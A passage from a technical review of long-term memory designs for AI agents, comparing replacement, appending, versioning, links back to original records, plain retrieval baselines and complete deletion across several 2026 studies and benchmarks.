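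Most of the stores held both the rule and the change, but the search often missed the change, or the model read it and still gave the old value. All six systems used GPT-4.1-mini, which also scored only 3% on each task with the whole history in its prompt, so better storage alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

The best results came from a single text file that Claude Opus 4.7 maintained. The model recorded which facts depended on which, and when one changed, it rewrote the facts that depended on it in place. On a subset of 20 histories, this method scored 32% on applying rules and 60% on recognising uncertainty. This is a good case for replacement, since the file contained the new value and the answering model only had to read it.

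The file lost history in return. It scored 20% on listing a fact's past values in order, compared with 70% when GPT-4.1-mini maintained it, and its exact recall of fixed details fell from 95% to 60%. It also cost about 23 times as much. Keeping versions of the rewritten lines might preserve the history, but *MEME* didn't test that. Graphiti keeps old values, yet it scored only 4% on listing them and 3% on exact recall, so in this test it was failing to find almost everything.

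### Updating too readily or too rarely

A store should accept a real change and ignore a rumour or an assistant's mistake. Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, measured both abilities in 56 short episodes. They call accuracy after valid updates plasticity, and accuracy after weak or unreliable challenges stability:

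| System | Plasticity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 91.1% | 85.7% |
| Cognee | 75.0% | 88.4% |
| LangMem | 63.4% | 67.0% |
| Graphiti | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| MemoryOS | 54.5% | 66.1% |
| Mem0 | 28.6% | 54.5% |

Memory systems with similar overall accuracy can differ in how well they recall current and previous values. LangMem answered 65.2% of all questions correctly and Graphiti 62.5%. LangMem did better on the current value, with 80.4% correct against Graphiti's 66.1%, but Graphiti did better on the previous value, with 96.4% against 67.9%. On these results, a builder who needs current addresses would choose LangMem, and one who needs past addresses would choose Graphiti.

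A-MEM, which keeps the original text of each note, scored 88.4% with Gemini 3 Flash, close to the 88.8% that the model scored with the complete episode in its prompt. A-MEM also depended most on the answering model. When Ding and Wu switched to Qwen3-32B, its total fell to 72.8%, while Graphiti's barely changed. This fits the general pattern that appending leaves more for the answering model to work out.

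Telling a real update from a rumour also requires knowing who said what. Ding and Wu manually checked wrong answers about sources and found that the retrieved memory had lost the source in 20 cases for Mem0 and two for A-MEM. A new version of a fact should therefore record its source as well as its date.

### When each option fits

Replacement suits facts whose past values nobody will need and whose current value the agent can look up again, such as whether a device is switched on. Updates should be explicit and come from a reliable source, because a single misreading erases the correct value.

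Appending is safer for ordinary conversation, where people mention changes indirectly and may later ask for a count or an old detail. It needs a capable answering model, dated entries, search results in date order, and a way to recognise notes that repeat the same source.

Versioning is worth the extra work for a limited set of clearly named facts that change repeatedly or have serious consequences if wrong, such as home addresses, medication and access rights. The system needs a way to reopen an earlier version and to record an unresolved conflict. Versioning also takes more computation when information arrives. Qin and Lu estimate that extracting values from one long history uses about 157,000 tokens and saves about 2,300 per question, so it reduces total token use after roughly 70 questions.

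Recording both when a fact became true and when the system learned it helps when news arrives late or someone may have to explain an old decision. Agents that run only briefly rarely need both times. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that ranking memories lower as they age is enough for most of these agents.

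## Keeping the original record beneath the summaries

A versioned store can restore an old value only if a model recorded that value correctly. For example, if the model left "which head office pays for" out of its notes on the retreat budget, no earlier version contains that detail. A system can avoid this problem by saving the original message before any model rewrites it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes this design as two stores. The first holds the original record, and the system only adds to it. The second holds summaries and extracted facts that a model writes from the first. Each item in the second store links to its source and is labeled with the version of the extraction step that produced it. Consolidation is reversible as long as the originals are kept, because the system can delete a wrong summary and write a new one from the source. An agent can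 also follow the link when a summary isn't detailed enough.

### One question the summary answers and one it doesn't

*From Lossy to Verified*, by Zhu and colleagues, presents TierMem, a system that saves conversations as unchanging pages of about 1,000 tokens. A model writes short summaries of each page, and the system links every summary to the pages behind it. To answer a question, the system first retrieves summaries. A small model called the router reads them and decides whether they are enough or the system should open the original pages.

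Two questions from LoCoMo show both outcomes. The first is what values John wants to teach his children. A summary includes the point that adopting a rescue dog teaches them responsibility and compassion, so the system answers from the summary without opening the originals.

The other asks which books Joanna has recommended to Nate. The summaries record that she recommended finding a fantasy series and approved of one he showed her, but they don't name it. The router detects that the titles are missing. The system then reads the pages linked to those summaries, and if the titles aren't there either, it searches all the pages for up to three rounds.

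After finding a missing detail, TierMem can save it as a new summary with a link to the page. Zhu and colleagues tested this by asking the same 1,540 questions three times. Between the first and third rounds, the number answered correctly from summaries alone rose from 819 to 1,083, and average token use fell from 3,958 to 2,419 per question. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Users rarely repeat all their questions, so the token savings would probably be smaller in practice.

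### What the router saves and what it misses

The researchers turned that feature off for their main test on LoCoMo. All three versions below used the same answering model and the same search components:

| What the system reads | Accuracy | Input tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 0.755 | 260 | 1.2 |
| Originals only | 0.873 | 7,398 | 17.2 |
| Summaries, then originals if the router asks | 0.851 | 3,980 | 6.8 |

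The paper reports a 54.1% saving in input tokens, but that figure excludes the 584 tokens per question that the router reads. Including those tokens, as in the table, reduces the saving to 46%. The tradeoff was worse on LongMemEval, where the router version saved 33% of input tokens but scored 0.752, compared with 0.808 for originals only.

Some other systems came close on LoCoMo. MemR3, which searches original text repeatedly, scored 0.860 with 4,586 input tokens, though it took 12.3 seconds. Mem0 used only 1,086 tokens but scored 0.684.

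To train the router, Zhu and colleagues generated two answers to each training question, one from summaries and one from originals. If the first was right, the correct decision was to answer from the summaries. If only the second was right, the correct decision was to open the originals. The router first learned to imitate GPT-5's decisions wherever they matched these labels. It then practised with a reward that balanced accuracy against reading:

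reward = correctness − a × (cost of reading) − b × (unnecessary reading)

Here a and b are fixed weights. Raising them makes the router open the originals less often.

A link to the original record helps only if the system follows it. The trained router opened the originals for 71.7% of the questions that needed them. Zhu and colleagues also examined 378 questions that the summary-only version got wrong. The router used summaries for 106 of these, and in 96 cases, about a quarter of the 378, the summaries didn't contain the answer. A second count in the same paper gives 148 such mistakes among 431 errors, about a third, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

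Joanna's book is a fairly easy case because the summary mentions a recommendation and visibly lacks a title. The rule about bookings over $500 would be harder because, if no summary mentions approval, nothing in a question about hiring a coach would indicate to the router that a rule exists.

Opening the originals doesn't guarantee a right answer either. On the questions where TierMem's router opened them, accuracy was 81.7%, and these questions accounted for about half of the system's remaining errors. Accuracy on the same questions fell to 77.5% when the system searched all the pages afresh instead of starting from the linked ones.

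### Letting the agent open the source itself

*Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Hippocam, which replaces a group of messages with a summary but keeps the messages as "children" of that summary. It may later summarise that summary along with others, so the history becomes a tree. Hippocam has no separate router. The agent can open any summary to see the level below, and it stops when it has enough detail. One test question needed two levels of recall and another needed one.

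When the researchers turned off access to the original record, accuracy on questions about revised facts in a 64,000-token history fell from 41.0% to 27.0%. Both conditions used the same saved memory, so the 14-point drop came from losing that access.

Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, apply the same idea to images. Their agent's notes link to saved episodes, which include the original screenshots. The agent can find an earlier visit to a cave by its coordinates, then check the screenshot for a detail that no note describes. On tasks in KiCad, a program for designing circuit boards, the agent earned an average reward of 0.440, compared with 0.400 for the best other memory system and 0.267 without persistent memory. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the links to episodes contributed.

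An agent is more likely to use a link well if it knows how much it would have to read. Jarmak recommends that each link show the size of the source and whether the saved text is complete. The system should also record which parts the agent opened, so that when an answer is wrong, a builder can see whether the agent ignored the link or read the source and still failed. Jarmak found only two practitioner accounts supporting this practice for long tool outputs, and no controlled study of whether it improves results.

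### A plain text log with pattern search

GrepMem uses no links. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) gave an agent a context window of 32,768 tokens. When the window is nearly full, the agent writes a summary and continues from it. Throughout, the system appends every message and tool result to a text file. After the first summary, the agent can search this file for a pattern, such as a name or an error code, and get back either the matching lines or a count of them.

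The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B separately with each of five ways of managing its context, using the same 4,000 exercises each time. Most exercises were research questions, and 15% were synthetic streams similar to ContextBench, one of the tests. In ContextBench, the agent reads between 33,000 and 968,000 tokens of records before it sees any questions.

These are the results after training for four of the five methods. MemGPT-style memory combines a notepad with a searchable message history:

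| Task | Summaries only | Hide old tool output | MemGPT-style | GrepMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench: exact values | 13.9% | 20.7% | 99.9% | 97.4% |
| ContextBench: finding and counting log entries | 6.6% | 6.6% | 50.0% | 95.3% |
| Three research questions in one session | 38.1% | 34.8% | 39.9% | 46.9% |
| Questions about an earlier task | 45.2% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 46.1% |

GrepMem scored 95% to 97% on ContextBench, while the two lossy methods scored at most 21%, which shows how much keeping the originals helps when a question depends on one exact string. The MemGPT-style memory did just as well as GrepMem on exact values because it could also search its old messages. GrepMem's large lead on log entries probably comes largely from its ability to count matching lines. GrepMem used 29% as many tokens as the MemGPT-style memory on ContextBench.

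Keeping the original records added almost nothing in the last row. Many of the questions in that row were about causes or changes of state, which a summary can preserve. GrepMem searched its log about 19 times per history and used 2.3 times as many tokens as summaries alone, and it scored 0.9 points higher.

GrepMem's 8.8-point lead over summaries on the research task appeared only after training. Before training, summaries alone scored 45.2% and GrepMem scored 40.9%. Training made the summary-only agent worse and GrepMem better, so their best scores differ by only 1.7 points. On the log task, training raised GrepMem from 75.0% to 95.3%. A builder who adds a log and a search tool to an untrained model may therefore see less benefit.

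Pattern search suits ContextBench because its questions are about specific keys and log entries. In ordinary conversation, the agent has to guess which words someone used months earlier, such as "allergic" or "nuts". The study also tested only one model.

### What consolidation adds to a searchable record

If a system already searches the original records, summaries are worth keeping only if they add something to that search. In *Mnemon*, Wang (2026) measured their contribution by removing them. Mnemon saves conversations as dated chunks of up to about 600 characters. A background job reads these chunks once and builds an index of topic timelines, dated histories of values that change, and standing instructions. Every entry links to the records it came from.

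When a question comes, a language model plans the searches, and a second model judges which of the retrieved records the reply needs. The answering model then receives the relevant index entries and up to 16 records. With GPT-4.1-mini, Mnemon scored 91.7% on LoCoMo and 83.8% on the smaller LongMemEval setting. These are the gains from having the index:

| Test | Points added by the index |
|---|---|
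| LoCoMo | 2.5 |
| LongMemEval | 4.4 |
| BEAM, 100,000 tokens of history | 6.2 |
| BEAM, 10 million tokens of history | 5.9 |

The index helped most when the words in the question didn't lead to the evidence, as with instructions given once or facts spread over many conversations. It could help with the $500 rule, because Mnemon puts standing instructions in the prompt without a search. Its timeline can also gather evidence that would otherwise take many searches, which offers a practical way around the theoretical limit on archive reads.

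The index is very lossy because the background job, to save money, reads only the first 240 characters of each assistant message and about 15% of a conversation's text overall. This would be reckless if the index replaced the conversation, but the full records are kept, so an ordinary search can still find details missing from the index.

Each gain in the table has a 95% interval above zero, but those intervals don't include variation between repeated runs. Two identical runs of an earlier version differed by up to 2.6 points, so the LoCoMo gain is uncertain. On a fifth benchmark, HaluMem, two judging models gave conflicting results on whether the index helped. Wang developed Mnemon on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, which may have inflated its scores on them. Mnemon ranked tenth of 12 systems on both BEAM tests.

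### Plain retrieval against complex systems

*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) compares a carefully built plain retrieval baseline with up to 12 memory systems. The baseline splits conversations into 256-token chunks and retrieves the 128 closest to the question. A second model then compares each of these with the question and passes the best 15 to the answering model.

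The baseline came first among the memory systems in six of seven combinations of benchmark and answering model. Its lead ranged from 0.13 points on LongMemEval, effectively a tie, to 5.53 points on MemoryAgentBench. The only system to beat it, MemMachine, also keeps the original conversation. Bao and colleagues reviewed 14 earlier studies and found that several had used weaker baselines, with large chunks, few results or no second ranking step. This may explain some of the apparent wins by complex systems. The pattern also agrees with the results of the episodic-only control, which beat most lesson-writing methods on household tasks.

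They then added three kinds of processing to the baseline, and its score on MemoryAgentBench fell each time:

| Version | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 48.3% | – |
| With a graph to expand the search | 42.5% | −5.8 |
| With summaries | 42.5% | −5.8 |
| With extracted facts | 28.7% | −19.6 |

The two studies used different tests and combined the sources differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Mnemon's gains. MemoryAgentBench includes tasks in which the model has to learn from worked examples, and extraction probably broke those examples up. Bao and colleagues also changed what the search ranked or which items it considered, whereas Mnemon reserves separate space for its index and still searches the records directly. Even when the originals are kept, added summaries can interfere with the search or the answering model.

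Bao and colleagues tested whether perfect search would have rescued the complex systems. They gave a selector access to everything each system had stored and told it which evidence was needed. The baseline and MemMachine reached about 57.5% on MEME, close to the 61.6% achieved with the right original messages. The systems that had rewritten the text remained further below that figure. Lost information doesn't explain the whole gap, since even the baseline fell short.

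### More records, more searching, more cost

A system that keeps everything can still fail to find what it needs, as plain retrieval's falling accuracy in AgingBench showed. Bao and colleagues found a related problem when they checked whether the retrieved text was enough to answer each question. Their baseline did better than every other system on this measure but supplied enough evidence for only 76% of MEME questions and 45% of MemoryAgentBench questions.

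Retrieving more text does not reliably help. On MemoryAgentBench, accuracy changed little when the baseline returned between 5 and 60 chunks, but fell by 14.6 points at 120 chunks. Removing the second ranking step lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. Improving the ranking therefore seems safer than returning more chunks.

Text takes little disk space. Mnemon's histories of 10 million tokens have about 90,000 records each, so at 600 characters per record the text takes at most about 54 megabytes, before embeddings and backups. A single search took 17 milliseconds on the 100,000-token histories but 248 milliseconds on the largest one, where all the searches for a typical question took 3.5 seconds. Wang's program compares the query with every record, and a standard approximate index would avoid much of this delay. The full cost per question rose by only 11% between the two sizes, because Mnemon limits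 how much text the models read.

Plain retrieval does less work when storing information and more when searching it. Bao and colleagues loaded a conversation of nearly a million tokens into several systems. Their plain retrieval baseline took 20 minutes, the next fastest system took more than three hours, and the slowest took 27 hours. In a smaller test, however, each search took about 2.3 seconds with the baseline and about 1.1 seconds with Mem0. Which system takes less time overall depends on how often people ask questions about what they have stored.

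### Deletion has to reach every copy

Keeping the original record lets a system correct a bad summary, but the extra copies also make information harder to delete completely. Suppose a user asks the assistant to forget her nut allergy. The allergy may be recorded in the original message, its embedding, a summary of her diet, a timeline and several of the assistant's saved replies. If the system deletes only the summary, the allergy will reappear when the system next rebuilds the summary from the original message. Deleting only the original message leaves the allergy in the summary.

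Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured the second mistake. They planted random codes in LongMemEval conversations, presented as the user's private session tokens. The agent's memory consisted of the original messages, extracted key facts or one-sentence summaries. The researchers then deleted the codes in different ways and tried to get the agent to reveal them. These are the shares of codes recovered with the model Gemma 3 12B:

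| What the system cleaned | Original messages | Key facts | One-sentence summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 21% | 19% |
| The originals only | 0% | 21% | 19% |
| The originals and everything derived from them | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Cleaning the originals made no difference to an agent that read key facts or summaries. With key facts, GPT-4o-mini's result was 20% before the deletion and 22% after. Three ways of cleaning the derived copies worked: writing new summaries from the cleaned text, removing the affected items, and replacing the code with a redaction mark.

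This part of the study used only 50 histories, so it could have missed a recovery rate of a few percent. Deletion was also unusually easy to check because each code was a unique string. The test covered only exact copies, not what an attacker could recover from embeddings or caches.

Ordinary facts leave traces in messages other than the one that states them. A user might delete "I'm allergic to nuts" but leave a question about replacing her adrenaline injector and a request for macarons without almonds. *MemCut* (2026) tests this with 456 invented secrets, each with its related evidence marked. Deleting the message that disclosed a secret made the secret much harder to recover through the memory system's own search. But even after a model had chosen ten more messages to delete, a reader that received the surviving evidence directly could still recover 39% to 76% of the secrets. The main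 difficulty was finding all the related messages. Links from a summary to its sources don't solve this, because two original messages can reveal the same fact without being linked to each other.

Hiding a memory from search is an even weaker way to forget it. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with MilaMem, which keeps a raw log and a separate searchable store. When a user asks MilaMem to forget something, it hides the matching memories from search but leaves them in the log. Its confirmation covers only the memories it hid, and other mentions of the same fact may remain visible.

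Goel and colleagues asked five memory systems to delete one fact and change another in each of 100 histories. They asked the same questions before and after these requests, and gave credit only if the agent had known the fact beforehand. MilaMem carried out 47% of the deletions, Letta 19% and the other three none. A change counted only if the agent also updated the facts that depended on the changed one, and no system carried out more than 3.7% of the changes.

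These figures partly reflect how the researchers connected each system. Mem0, for example, can delete a record by its identifier, but the test didn't give the agent access to that function. The 47% measures only what the agent would reveal. All the facts that MilaMem had "forgotten" were still in its log, where an engineer or an intruder could read them.

### An order for the design decisions

A builder can settle the main choices in the order in which data moves through the system:

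1. What to store unaltered. User messages and tool results that nobody could reproduce come first, saved before any model summarises them. This is also the point at which to reject material that the user doesn't want stored, since it then needs no deletion later. Filters make mistakes in both directions, though. When Goel and colleagues added one to MilaMem, recall of prohibited facts fell from as much as 100% to at most 15.6%, but recall of permitted facts also fell from 100% to 84.5%. A permitted fact that the filter rejects has no original to go back to.

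2. How long to keep it. If privacy rules require early deletion of the originals, the system should check important summaries against them first, while it can still correct mistakes. Jarmak treats the expiry date and the links as one decision, because deleting a source breaks every link to it. The agent should see that the source has expired instead of receiving an empty result that looks like a failed search.

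3. When to consolidate. Plain retrieval is a sensible starting point, with summaries added when tests show that they improve answers or save enough reading. The cost of building them depends heavily on the length of the history. At Wang's prices, indexing one LongMemEval history costs about as much as answering five questions, while indexing a 10-million-token history costs about as much as answering 300. The job can run in the background, and it should read the originals instead of earlier summaries.

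4. What to link. Every summary, extracted fact, timeline entry and saved reply needs links to all its sources, plus the version of the process that wrote it. The system should be able to follow these links in both directions. An agent goes from a summary to its source when it needs a detail, and a deletion goes from the source to everything derived from it.

5. How a deletion reaches every copy. The system has to remove the original and its embedding, then rebuild each linked summary from the sources that remain. It also has to clear caches and change logs, and deal with backups, either by deleting them or by destroying the keys that decrypt them. A search for related messages can then show the user what else might reveal the fact. The builder can test all this before launch by planting a unique code and an ordinary personal fact, deleting both, and looking for them in the agent's answers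 and in every file the system keeps.
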